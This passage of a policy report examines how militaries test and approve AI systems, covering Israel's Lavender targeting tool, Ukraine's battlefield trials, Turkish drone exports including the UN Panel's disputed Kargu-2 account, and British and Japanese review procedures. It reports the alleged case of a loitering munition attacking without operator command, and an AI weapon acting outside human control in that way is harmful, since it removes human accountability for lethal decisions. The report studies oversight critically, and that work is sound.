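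The people checking the sample could also have made the same mistakes as the software. B. said a common error arose when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother. A checker who relied on the same phone records would have confirmed the wrong man. If 5% of the names that the checkers confirmed were in fact wrong, the true error rate would be

0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.145,

or about 5,400 people out of 37,000.

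The sample also may not have measured whether the people Lavender flagged were valid targets. The IDF's own procedure requires a target to belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities. According to the officers, the staff instead checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, so they could have counted a civil servant as a correct identification. Because the sample included only flagged names, it could not measure how many militants Lavender missed. It was also taken in October, before most of the population had fled and many phones had changed hands, so it did not measure how well the system worked after that.

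The same performance can sound much better when the errors are measured against all civilians. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 wrong flags affected fewer than 2 in every 1,000 civilians. A company selling such a system could truthfully advertise that it clears more than 99.8% of civilians.

Even knowing the exact error rate would not settle whether it was acceptable. B. defended the statistical approach by saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious because grief and anger also cause mistakes. Khlaaf and West nevertheless reject average human performance as a safety threshold. They argue that AI fails in different and less predictable ways, and that elected institutions should decide how much risk to accept, while technical experts only measure it. In the officers' account, the army made that decision by itself. B.'s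 comparison also cannot be checked from public information, because Israel has not published an error rate for analysts working without Lavender.

### What strikes teach and what trials teach

Combat improves a system only if someone checks the results. After strikes on individuals in earlier wars, intelligence staff checked whether the target had died and who else had been killed, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. +972 Magazine's sources said the army saved time by dropping this check for junior suspects marked with AI. The air force reported whether the building had been destroyed, and the officers moved on to the next target.

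The sources described a similar gap in the estimates of civilian harm. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. A house where ten people had lived, in a half-empty neighbourhood, counted as five people, even if displaced families were sheltering there. According to the sources, nobody watched the houses to check the estimates.

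If the sources are correct, thousands of strikes produced plenty of information about bombs but very little about whether Lavender had selected the right people. The IDF says it investigates exceptional incidents, and that commanders must judge proportionality by what they know before a strike, not by its results. That is the correct legal test, but engineers need the results to improve a system.

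Poor feedback can even make a system worse. If an army recorded every man it killed as a militant because the software had marked him as one, and later trained the software on those records, the training would reinforce the software's errors. There is no public evidence that the IDF did this. In a designed trial, testers prevent this problem by establishing the correct answers independently of the system.

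The vehicle-spotting drone shows how the two kinds of evidence differ.

| | Combat feedback | Designed trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The crew may never learn whether a burning vehicle was a tank or a lorry. | Testers placed the vehicles and know what each one is. |
| Selection of cases | The enemy and the crew's own choices determine what the drone meets. A tank it misses may leave no record. | Testers choose the mix of vehicles and conditions, but may leave out a trick they did not imagine. |
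| Independence | Attacks in one battle share the same light, ground and intelligence. The people reporting results may also be responsible for them. | Testers can spread trials over many days and places, and let outsiders score them. |
| Cost of error | People may die before anyone notices the fault. | The testers usually lose only time and equipment. |

Combat is better than trials at revealing failures nobody expected, but worse at measuring how often a known failure occurs. An army can run trials first and then investigate a random sample of attacks. The sample should include attacks that seemed to go well, because hitting a wrongly chosen target may look like a success to the crew.

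### Ukraine's battlefield testing

Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), a journal on humanitarian work, describes Gaza, Ukraine and Lebanon as a testing ground for autonomous weapons. Ukraine has made battlefield testing an official programme. Since 2025 its Brave1 initiative has invited foreign companies to send weapons for trials at the front. The companies then receive reports on how the weapons performed. Under a separate scheme, drone units earn points for hits they document on video and spend the points on equipment in Brave1's online market.

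Video gives Ukraine better ground truth than a report that a building has collapsed. But the points create a selection problem because they reward hits, which leaves units little reason to submit failures. Suppose units launch 1,000 drones, of which 400 hit valid targets, 550 miss and 50 hit the wrong thing. If the units submit only the 400 valid hits, an analyst with no other data cannot calculate the rate of misses or wrong targets. Recording every launch would solve much of this problem.

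Ukraine has a strong argument for accepting such imperfect evidence, because a weapon could become obsolete before a long trial ends. Brave1's legal and ethical review also comes before combat use, which in principle adds to earlier checks rather than replacing them. Ukraine's experience suggests that battlefield testing can quickly show whether a drone flies through jamming and hits what its pilot aims at. That experience is much weaker evidence that software can tell a soldier from a civilian.

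### The five questions for Israel

| Question | Israel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is there a duty to test before fielding? | No duty specific to military AI is publicly known. Israel's UN submission calls for legal reviews but does not mention testing. |
| Who tests? | This is mostly secret. Intelligence staff reportedly checked Lavender themselves. No strictly independent tester of military AI is publicly known. |
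| Who approves? | The IDF says that an intelligence officer approves each target and a commander each strike. It has not said who approves a new AI tool for use. |
| Can someone waive the rule? | There is no published AI rule to waive. Officers say the army relaxed its checks on Lavender's output during the war, which the IDF denies. |
| What does the government publish? | General principles, announcements of new bodies and a description of Habsora and Lavender. It does not publish the full targeting procedure, accuracy figures or test results. |

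### What would settle the matter

The most useful figure would be the rate at which analysts rejected the tools' suggestions. If Lavender was wrong one time in ten and analysts caught all its errors, they should have rejected about one name in ten. If they rejected only one in a hundred, they caught at most a tenth of the errors. The IDF could publish this rate, and the typical time an analyst spent on each name, without revealing an intelligence source.

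It would also help to know the original sample's size and date, the threshold in force and the evidence the checkers used. A better audit would draw names from across the range of scores and hide the scores from the reviewers. Two teams would independently judge each person, using evidence the software had never processed. This would measure the error rate at every threshold and give some idea of how many militants the system missed.

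Neither step requires publishing secret files. Israel's state comptroller already audits the defence establishment and could inspect the records under existing secrecy rules. A rejection rate close to one in ten, with logs showing long examinations, would support the IDF's account, while almost no rejections after 20-second checks would support the officers' account.

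## Do safety standards travel with exported weapons? Turkey

Israel can keep its test records from the public, but a foreign government that is about to buy a weapon is better placed to ask for them. It has leverage because it can withhold the money, and it has a reason to ask because its own soldiers will work near the weapon. Exports could spread good testing if buyers insist on proof that an AI model works, or bad testing if they settle for a combat video and a price list.

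Turkey is a useful case because it sells so many weapons. Its defence and aviation exports rose 48% to $10.054 billion in 2025, according to official figures in C4 Defence. That already exceeds the government's 2026 target of $8 billion, reported in Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye's 2026 defense strategy targets quantum and AI breakthroughs*. The total covers all defence and aviation goods, so we can't tell from it how much came from drones. Baykar, the best-known Turkish drone maker, has announced orders for its TB2 from more than 30 countries. A crew on the ground flies the TB2 and decides when to fire, so these orders were mostly not for autonomous weapons.

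Some safety standards travel with exported Turkish weapons, mainly those for flying safely and connecting to allied networks. No contract or export rule is publicly known to require evidence that an AI model recognises its targets correctly.

### Who buys, tests and certifies

Turkey's Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), which answers to the president, buys weapons for the armed forces, funds the firms that develop them and promotes exports. Daily Sabah reports that SSB's AI talent cluster, SAYZEK, links universities with arms companies and aims to make Turkey a world leader in AI-powered defence technology. Turkey began to prioritise autonomous systems, especially drones, in 2011, according to *Geleceğin Savaşını Etkinleştiren Teknoloji* (2024), a book chapter on Turkish defence AI.

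The armed forces use the systems and try them out in exercises. In October 2026 the navy showed uncrewed systems to invited observers off Antalya, with 18 ships, 11 aircraft and 1,300 personnel (Anadolu Agency's *Milli İnsansız Deniz Sistemleri Tatbikatı-2026'nın "Seçkin Gözlemci Günü" tamamlandı*). Another exercise included the first field use of 53 new weapon systems, according to TRT Haber's *Türkiye'nin 53 yeni silahı ilk kez sahnede*. Many of them had probably gone through earlier, unpublished trials. But an exercise with an audience is a poor way to find a failure rate, because the organisers want everything to work.

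The army also helps with sales. Its infantry school coordinated a display at which two Turkish firms showed foreign delegations how drones work with ground robots, as Anadolu Agency's *İnsansız sistemlerin güçleri sahada birleşiyor* describes. Soldiers can explain a weapon to other soldiers better than a salesman can, but a school that presents a product to foreign customers is in an awkward position if it later finds a fault.

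SSB introduced Turkey's national scheme for certifying defence products, the Defence Industry Qualified Product List Programme, at an Istanbul arms fair in August 2021. Sariibrahimoglu reports in *Turkey initiates life cycle management platform and product qualification process domestically* that the company TRtest runs the scheme, checking products against national standards at Turkish facilities. The published account gives no criteria for AI. TRtest is separate from the manufacturers but affiliated with SSB, the buyer. South Korea's quality agency has the same weakness, since it is not independent of the buyer either.

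The newest part of the system is ALFA, an exercise for AI, quantum technology and autonomous systems. In SSB's *ALFA-2026 Yapay Zekâ, Kuantum ve Otonom Sistemler Tatbikatı Bilgi İstek Dokümanı* (2026), a request for information issued in January, the agency said it wanted to see what firms' uncrewed systems could do in real field conditions, show that different makes could work together, and give firms a chance to test. It planned five scenarios:

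- one control station for uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats
- navigation and mapping inside buildings and tunnels without satellite signals
- swarms
- protection of undersea cables and pipelines
- drone swarms that exchange encryption keys by quantum methods

A sixth was open to proposals from groups of at least two organisations. For the tunnel scenario, SSB cited an underground robotics contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2019, so at least part of the exercise had an American precedent.

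ALFA took place in October 2026. Haberler's *Savunma Sanayii Başkanı Görgün, ALFA 2026'da konuştu* (2026) reports that SSB's head, Haluk Görgün, spoke there on Turkey's contribution to NATO. It is harder to establish how much testing took place. In January SSB asked firms for performance figures, made them vouch for their own answers and reserved the right to inspect. It provided the site and the permits, and the firms paid their own costs. SSB set no pass mark, named no one to score the results and barred firms from discussing the request with third parties without its written permission.

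In an exercise like this, SSB could compare the firms' models directly at little extra cost. It could place 100 vehicles at positions the firms did not know and record every one that each firm's drone missed or misidentified.

### Is there a rule for testing AI weapons?

Turkey has no known public rule on testing AI weapons, and the rules and plans it has published are mostly civilian. The Government of Turkey's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024) assigned the state research council TÜBİTAK to develop tools for auditing trustworthy AI, guidelines on "algorithmic accountability" and a method for technical audits. It named several civilian bodies to help, but not SSB or the defence ministry.

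The presidential programme for 2026 goes further. *Türkiye’s 2026 AI Strategy and the Logic of Middle Power Autonomy*, a commentary from the Ankara think tank SETA, describes plans for risk assessment, certification and monitoring of AI across the public sector. It discusses defence separately, as a field for research projects on autonomous platforms, coordinated drones and electronic warfare, and does not mention certification there. The armed forces are part of the public sector, so the new procedures could in principle cover them, but most governments exempt defence from such rules, as South Korea did in its AI Basic Act.

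A presidential decree also created an AI directorate in December 2025, but it has no publicly known role in testing or approving weapons. Daily Sabah reports that the Turkish Intelligence Academy has since treated the capacity to test, verify, certify and audit AI as a long-term goal. This suggests that the state does not yet have enough of that capacity.

| Question | Turkey, early December 2026 |
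|---|---|
| Is there a duty to test before fielding? | No duty specific to military AI is publicly known. Turkey has endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, which is not binding, and is not a party to Additional Protocol I. |
| Who tests? | Manufacturers, the armed forces and TRtest, which is affiliated to SSB. No strictly independent tester of military AI is publicly known. |
| Who approves? | SSB manages purchases, and a committee under the president takes the main procurement decisions. No senior review of autonomous weapons is publicly known. |
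| Can someone waive the rule? | There is no published AI rule to waive. |
| What does the government publish? | Export totals, exercise plans and civilian AI strategies. It does not routinely publish test results or criteria for AI weapons. |

### Turkey's case for testing at home

Turkish officials see foreign testing as another form of dependence. Brookings' *Can Turkey's defense industry deliver strategic autonomy for Ankara* traces the country's modern arms industry to the Cyprus crises of the 1960s, when Turkey wanted to stop relying on American weapons. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, the United States imposed an arms embargo that lasted until 1978. That history gives Turkey reason to worry that a foreign laboratory could delay its weapons by withholding a certificate.

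Ismail Demir, who headed SSB when it launched the qualification scheme, said that Turkish makers of components and subsystems sometimes had to send products to accredited institutions abroad, because they needed the same certificates as the foreign products they were replacing. Testing abroad took longer and cost more. Another reason to test AI at home is that a foreign laboratory that measures when a model fails also learns how to fool it.

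The second half of Turkey's case rests on NATO. SSB planned to run two of the ALFA scenarios through interfaces that follow STANAG 4817, an alliance standard for controlling different kinds of uncrewed platforms, and to send the combined picture to NATO centres in real time. It also planned to coordinate the scenarios with a NATO innovation event in Canada that week. Turkey's customers are often allies too. The head of Aselsan, a large defence electronics company, said in Anadolu Agency's *ASELSAN Genel Müdürü Akyol* that more than half of its exports in 2025 went to NATO-aligned countries. On this argument, Turkey does not need foreign certifiers to hold it to standards, because its weapons must already meet allied standards to be useful to allies.

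The argument about dependence seems sound to us on cost, speed and secrecy, but it is weaker on trust. Buyers value a foreign certificate because the laboratory, unlike SSB, does not gain from the sale. Turkey could make up for much of this disadvantage by publishing its criteria and letting a buyer's engineers watch the trials.

The argument about NATO depends on what its standards cover. As with South Korean and American forces, sharing a format does not mean sharing a minimum level of performance, and a drone that mistakes every lorry for a tank could still comply with STANAG 4817. NATO does work on the harder problem of making AI reliable. A list of alliance research groups circulated by Turkey's defence ministry (MSB) includes one on defending machine learning against deliberate attack, due to run until 2027, but such research is still some way from a requirement that sellers must meet.

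### What the UN Panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The most famous Turkish AI weapon is the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition with four rotors made by STM, which is state-owned (Al-Monitor, *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots*, 2021). Many people believe that in Libya in 2020 it became the first machine to kill a person without being told to. This belief comes from a few sentences by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country.

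On 27 March 2020, the prime minister of the UN-recognised government in Tripoli announced an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. Turkey was helping the government with warships, air defences, drones and advisers. The Panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

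The Panel stated without qualification that weapons of this type took part in the campaign and could attack without a data link. It did not describe a particular attack by a Kargu-2, or say that one attacked while disconnected or killed anyone. The "or" leaves open whether ordinary armed drones hit the convoys. An attack without a link also need not be autonomous in the Pentagon's sense, since an operator may pick a target before the link is cut and leave the weapon to follow it. The word "find" suggests that the weapon looks for targets itself, but the passage gives no evidence of how anyone had used that capability.

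Later accounts tended to lose these distinctions. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* quoted the key sentence but replaced the mention of armed drones with an ellipsis, leaving only the autonomous weapons. But The Independent kept "may" in its headline, *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the Panel had not said for certain that such systems killed anyone.

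The Panel's line about "significant casualties" also caused confusion. It comes straight after a mention of the Pantsir, a Russian-made air defence system, and most naturally refers to destroyed Pantsirs. In a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the journalist took it to mean Haftar's soldiers.

Experts quoted in the same article disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn thought the Panel "heavily implies" that machine learning chose targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but did not accept that anyone knew it had done so, and noted that missiles and howitzers were also used in the same battle. The question may never be settled because, as Kallenborn explained, a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode looks exactly like one under manual control from the outside.

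STM's brochure had advertised onboard learning algorithms that could deal with "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". After the story spread, the company's chief executive denied that the drone could select and attack a target without an operator's command. The brochure and the denial are hard to reconcile, though STM may have meant that the software tracks a target and a person then confirms it. Either way, STM did not defend an attack without an operator as normal practice. Under the test that separates a breach from a lowered norm, this is slight evidence that the expectation of human control survived.

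The Panel's firmest finding was that Turkey had breached the embargo by supplying the Kargu-2, a breach it identified on 27 May 2020. It also recorded how other Turkish weapons arrived. In June 2020, three Turkish frigates escorted one cargo ship to Misrata, and their crews said it carried medical supplies. The Panel called this explanation "totally unconvincing".

None of this reveals how well STM had tested the drone or how often it failed.

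### What a buyer receives

Tripoli paid for some of Turkey's support. The Panel published letters from 2019 in which Libyan officials asked to transfer up to about €170 million to a Turkish armaments group, almost certainly for weapons. Turkey also provided training in infantry skills, diving, artillery observation and the use of howitzers. The Panel lists no course on the Kargu-2, perhaps because there wasn't one, because Turkish personnel operated the weapon, or because the Panel did not hear of one.

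Peacetime contracts are more orderly, but governments rarely publish them. Poland's 2021 order for 24 TB2s, the first by another NATO member, also included training, simulators and logistics. A buyer of the vehicle-spotting drone, for example, may receive five things that affect safety.

| What the buyer may receive | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness papers | The drone is unlikely to crash on people below. | Whether the model can tell a tank from a lorry. |
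| Training | Crews can launch, steer and recall it. | Whether they know how often the model is wrong, and when to doubt it. |
| Software updates | The seller will fix faults and add new types of vehicle. | Whether anyone repeats the old tests, and whether the buyer may refuse an update. |
| Use conditions | The buyer has promised not to resell the drone or use it for certain purposes. | In what weather and terrain tests showed that it works. |
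| Test data | The error rate in the seller's conditions. | The error rate in the buyer's. |

Airworthiness is the most developed of these. NATO's main standard for larger fixed-wing drones, STANAG 4671, applies to aircraft between 150 and 20,000 kilograms, which includes the TB2 but not a quadcopter like the Kargu-2. It covers areas such as structure, engines and the control link. National authorities, not NATO, decide whether an aircraft complies. An ally that wants to fly a foreign drone over its own towns has a reason to ask for evidence of compliance.

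A little arithmetic shows how much the papers can leave out. Suppose the drone's airworthiness file supports a rate of one crash in 10,000 flying hours, and that its model wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles as tanks. In 1,000 hours the buyer should expect

1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 crashes.

If the drone films 40 civilian vehicles an hour, it will also produce

1,000 × 40 × 0.02 = 800 false targets.

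The buyer has a certificate for the first number but nothing for the second. Most of the 800 may do no harm if the crew checks each one, but to do that the crew needs to know to expect 800.

Test data would help the buyer most, but the seller's results from Turkey may not hold in the buyer's terrain. Sixty independent trials in that terrain without a failure would support a failure rate there below about 5%, regardless of the seller's results.

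### Export rules in Turkey, Israel and South Korea

Governments could make testing a condition of export licences, since no weapon is supposed to leave the country without one. Turkey's defence ministry issues licences under a 2004 law. Israel requires companies to get permission even to market a weapon abroad. South Korea's procurement agency, DAPA, approves exports but also promotes them. None of the three countries is publicly known to require evidence of an AI model's accuracy before granting a licence.

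International rules have the same gap. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its parties to make transfers that break a UN embargo, and obliges them to assess whether a buyer might use the weapons for serious violations of the laws of war. An official doing that assessment could reasonably ask how often a model confuses buses with troop carriers, but the treaty does not require it. South Korea is a party to the treaty, while Israel and Turkey have signed but not ratified it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of exporting states, sorts drones by range and payload, so two drones that match on both fall into the same category however well their models perform.

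Licensing officials mostly consider who will use a weapon. In 2021 Canada cancelled its export permits for the TB2's cameras after concluding that Azerbaijan had used them in Nagorno-Karabakh, contrary to Turkey's assurances. Turkey switched to a camera made by Aselsan. The episode supports SSB's case for independence. It also suggests that a supplier who demanded rigorous testing as a condition of selling a single part might lose the customer without improving the weapon.

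The three countries export different weapons. Israel has exported loitering munitions for decades, including the Harpy, which dives onto radars. The UN Panel listed a Harpy among the weapons that reached the Tripoli government but did not name a state responsible for the transfer. Whatever conditions Israel attached to the original sale, a weapon transferred this way is likely to arrive without training, updates or test records. South Korea's largest recent orders have been for tanks, howitzers, light combat aircraft and air defence missiles, so its customers have had less reason to ask about machine-learning models. But it is the only one of the three publicly known to be drafting an AI weapons standard partly as a selling point.

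### Lax practice or allied certificates?

Libya is the strongest evidence for the claim that Turkish exports spread lax practice. Turkey broke a binding embargo and disguised its cargo, so a clause about testing would not have stopped it. The case shows less about buyers, because Tripoli was under attack and needed weapons at once, and there is no public record of what evidence it asked for. The practice would become a norm only if other states asked for less evidence because of what happened in Libya, and no such case is publicly known. Later customers may have bought Turkish drones because they were cheap and available.

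Some evidence supports the claim that buyers demand allied certification. Demir complained that Turkish firms had to get certificates abroad, which shows that such certificates matter in this trade and that manufacturers will pay for them when they have to. SSB's use of a NATO interface at ALFA also supports the claim. But Demir was talking about parts and subsystems, and the interface standard concerns communication. Neither shows that a customer has ever turned down a Turkish weapon because the seller could not document its model's errors.

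Both claims can be true of the same drone, since a NATO member might reject it over a faulty control link but accept its recognition software based on a demonstration. This looks like the most likely pattern from the public evidence. It would be unfair to blame Turkey alone, because buyers can only insist on a certificate that somebody issues. Airworthiness standards spread because allies agreed on a text, set up authorities to apply it and refused to fly aircraft that didn't meet it. Buyers are not publicly known to demand any equivalent NATO standard for models that identify targets.

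Poland or any other customer could already require the standard test record described earlier in its next drone contract, and have its own engineers repeat a sample of the trials. Turkish firms that wanted the order would then have a commercial reason to test, just as they once had a commercial reason to get their components certified abroad.

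## Do written rules stop an untested system from being fielded?

A foreign buyer can reject a drone that comes without test records. When a ministry develops or buys a drone for its own forces, someone inside the ministry must be able to reject it. People who think middle powers are converging on the US framework of 2020 to 2023 can cite the rules some ministries have written, but those who suspect decoupling ask which systems these rules have stopped.

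Britain and Japan have published procedures for military AI as well as principles. Both procedures give officials real chances to stop a bad system, but neither sets a threshold that a system must meet to pass.

### Britain: compulsory tests with room to bend

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to almost all of the ministry's AI, including software that recognises objects in surveillance footage, tools that suggest courses of action and language models used in personnel work. It excludes low-risk office tools but is broader in scope than the Pentagon's 2023 directive.

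Every project starts with an ethical risk assessment, which combines the likelihood and the impact of harm into one of five ratings. The rating determines who must approve the project:

- minor or moderate: the service or agency running the project, which may delegate the decision
- major: a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments
- severe or critical: the ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister.

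The rating measures the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended, so it can understate the risk of a system that relies on a person to catch its errors. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, describes the ministry's example of how its planned Digital Targeting Web might work. Sensors detect a threat, and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm it. Suppose a vehicle-spotting drone wrongly marks 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as tanks. An assessor who assumes that the deciders catch 95% of these errors would expect one to get through. If tired deciders catch only half, ten get through. The assumption about the deciders could therefore change the rating of the same drone and software, and with it the seniority of the person who approves the project.

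JSP 936 sets stricter requirements for test evidence than any other published middle-power text described so far. Developers must keep separate data for training the model, testing it during development and having a separate team verify the result. Tests must cover the conditions in which forces will use the system, including realistic rare cases, and must show that it behaves safely outside those conditions. After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new. AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standard of confidence, so the ministry may have to run extra tests when a supplier's evidence falls short.

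These rules set no numerical thresholds. The ministry wants confidence "commensurate" with the risk, and the person who owns the risk judges whether the evidence is good enough. Where AI replaces a person or an older machine, a team may argue that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. Khlaaf and West reject this kind of threshold.

The rules do give officials grounds to refuse a system. Officials must not adopt AI that is so hard to assure that too much risk remains. They must halt development or use if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. They must also withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

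Teams may also "tailor" requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. The passage on tailoring names no official who must agree to this. The cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will do so.

### What the British ministry has reported

*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence's own account of the first year, reports that seventeen organisations, from the Army to the defence science laboratory, had each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers submit yearly statements that must be based on evidence an auditor could check. More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A government that wanted only the appearance of a rule would not need to do this much, so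 this counts against simple decoupling.

But the officers do not test or certify systems. The ministry called its progress "formative" and said a shortage of qualified staff was the biggest challenge across all the statements. In its report, the ministry does not say how many systems have each risk rating, and it mentions no outside audit and no system that an official refused or halted.

An ethics panel of academics, industry figures and a campaigner advises the ministry but cannot block a system. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the panel met in December 2025 for the first time since February, and members asked to meet more often. There, Alexander Blanchard of SIPRI argued that a wrong output from decision-support software does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so ministries should concentrate on whether users can challenge,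 correct or ignore the software. By that standard, a British test of the drone would have to include its crew.

In June 2026 the leaders of the UK Ministry of Defence wrote to all staff that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. Their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), announced a taskforce for rapid delivery and promised the latest commercial models "as soon as possible across all classifications". It resembles Hegseth's January strategy but does not call testing a blocker. It promises a legal and ethical framework, and proposes exploring with the government's AI Security Institute how to quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task".

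The ministry had promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No replacement appears to be public. Rules for particular kinds of equipment are also unfinished. Allison (2026) reported in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* that in September the ministry and its maritime regulator were still working out how to classify these vessels while the navy expanded its use of them.

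Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry carries out its policies. They note that the government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. JSP 936 already makes much of the testing mandatory on paper, but outsiders cannot tell how often teams drop tests by tailoring the requirements, so the call for openness may matter more.

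### Japan: a review that can cancel a project

Japan's defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced his ministry's rules on 6 June 2025. He linked the use of AI to new ways of fighting and a rapidly declining population (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). The rules cover research and development projects that put machine learning into defence equipment, mainly prototypes. They do not cover finished weapons that Japan buys abroad.

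The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) divides equipment into two risk classes. Equipment is low-risk if its AI does not affect any function with destructive capability, and the project office then mostly does its own assessment. All other equipment must go through a legal and policy review before the project starts. The text does not name the official who makes the initial classification and leaves detailed procedures to separate rules.

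This test depends on whether the AI affects a weapon, not on how much harm it could do. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) illustrated the guideline with slides of possible uses, from carrying supplies and patients to destroying enemy ground vehicles. A self-driving ambulance would count as low-risk under the guideline's definition, although a navigation error could kill the patient.

In Japan's legal and policy review, legal experts and the responsible offices assess the planned system. The ministry cancels the project if forces could not use the system lawfully or if it would be a lethal weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". The Pentagon's 2023 directive does not prohibit such weapons. Japan's prohibition is narrow, however, because a designer can add a small human role and argue that the weapon no longer operates completely alone.

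Systems that pass the legal and policy review are classed as high-risk and go through technical reviews, for example before the project starts and before design approval, trials and operations. The reviewers are ministry staff with AI expertise, who consult outsiders when necessary. They check for clear human responsibility, users' understanding, fairness, verifiability, reliability, safety and legal compliance. The guideline calls for several performance measures and for data that resemble real operations, but it sets no thresholds. It states that a failed legal and policy review ends a project, but does not state this for a failed technical review.

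American influence is clear. The Japanese ministry reprinted the ten measures of the 2023 Political Declaration and used 14 tools from the Pentagon's toolkit to show how a team might carry out the ministry's technical checks. One tool is a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system, which cannot show whether that trust is warranted. The ministry also added its own reviewers and prohibition, so it seems to have adapted the American material more than copied it.

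The Japan Times called objectivity a key challenge because ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects. It added that the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about their AI data. The guideline does not require the ministry to announce a cancellation, so outsiders might never hear of one.

### Australia and France

In a 2019 paper to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Australia said it relies on a "system of control", a series of checks from design and testing through training and rules of engagement to a review after use. In 2021 Australian defence scientists published a method for ethical AI that included a checklist and a risk matrix, but they did not present it as official policy. The Australian government's general AI policy excluded the defence portfolio when it took effect in September 2024. The 2019 and 2021 documents would help an engineer plan tests, but neither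 sets out tiers of approval like Britain's.

France opposes fully autonomous lethal weapons, and its defence ethics committee published an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in 2021. An ethics opinion can influence which weapons a state develops, but it is not a procedure for testing them.

### One drone, two procedures

Suppose the vehicle-spotting drone carries a warhead. Its software marks vehicles, a soldier picks one, and the drone attacks it. The drone has passed all 30 of its trials, which were held in open country by day. A general wants to use it in towns within a month.

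| Stage | Where Britain could halt it | Where Japan could halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Before work begins | The approver for its risk rating can refuse. | The legal and policy review can cancel the project. |
| Design | A change that raises the risk triggers a new assessment and may need a more senior approver. | Technical reviewers examine the design before approval. |
| Trials | The risk owner can reject the evidence as too thin. | Technical reviewers can object before trials start. |
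| Handover to the forces | The receiving organisation's responsible AI officer must understand and accept the risk. | Technical reviewers meet again before operations start. |
| In service | Users must withdraw it if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. | The guideline does not cover this stage. |
| After an update | Testers must check old and new behaviour. | The guideline does not cover this, unless the update is part of a new development project. |

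The 30 trials are evidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%, and they provide no evidence about how the drone performs in towns. A British risk owner who followed JSP 936 would have to either ask for trials in towns or approve the drone for open country only, because tests must cover the conditions of use. But if the general insisted, the team could tailor the requirement, record the extra risk and field the drone. JSP 936 also contains no rule that makes 30 trials too few.

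In Japan, the legal and policy review would probably approve the drone because a soldier picks each target. The technical reviewers should then object that daytime trials in open country do not resemble fighting in a town. They would have a good argument but no figure to cite, and the general could reply that the guideline calls for flexibility.

The two procedures differ more for an unarmed drone that only marks vehicles on a screen. JSP 936 still covers it. In Japan, its class would depend on whether the screen feeds a weapon. If officials decided it did not, the project office could assess its own drone, even if soldiers used the marks to direct artillery.

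Both procedures make it harder for an untested drone to reach troops without anybody noticing. They do much less to stop a senior official who knows the drone is untested and accepts the risk, so written rules of this kind control who takes the risk more than how much risk they take. In wartime, accepting the risk may be the right decision, and it is better for an identifiable official to make that decision than for nobody to make it.

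### The five questions in seven states

The table below applies the report's five questions to Britain, Japan, the United States and the four states examined earlier, as of early December 2026.

| State | Is there a duty to test military AI before fielding? | Who tests? | Who approves? | Can someone waive the rule? | What does the government publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, including for decision support | Developers, with a separate team for verification | Depends on the risk rating, up to ministers | Teams can tailor requirements | JSP 936, a progress report and panel minutes, but no test results in any of them |
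| Japan | The guideline calls for testing in development projects | Project offices, with future users; ministry specialists review | Ministry review meetings; the guideline names no final approver | The ministry decides case by case for projects begun before June 2025 | The guideline, which does not require publication of reviews |
| India | No binding duty specific to AI is publicly known | Developers, DRDO and the services | CEMILAC for flight safety; any senior review of autonomous weapons is not public | Not public | Five principles; criteria and results are not public |
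| South Korea | Ordinary trials; AI standards are in draft | Developers and the forces | DAPA for entry to trials; any senior AI review is not public | No published AI rule to waive | Principles, plans and research, but not routine results |
| Israel | Not public | Mostly not public | Officers approve targets; who approves new tools is not public | Not public | General principles; results are not public |
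| Turkey | No duty specific to AI is publicly known | Manufacturers, the forces and TRtest | A presidential committee for main purchases; any AI review is not public | No published AI rule to waive | Exercise plans and civilian strategies, but not routine results |
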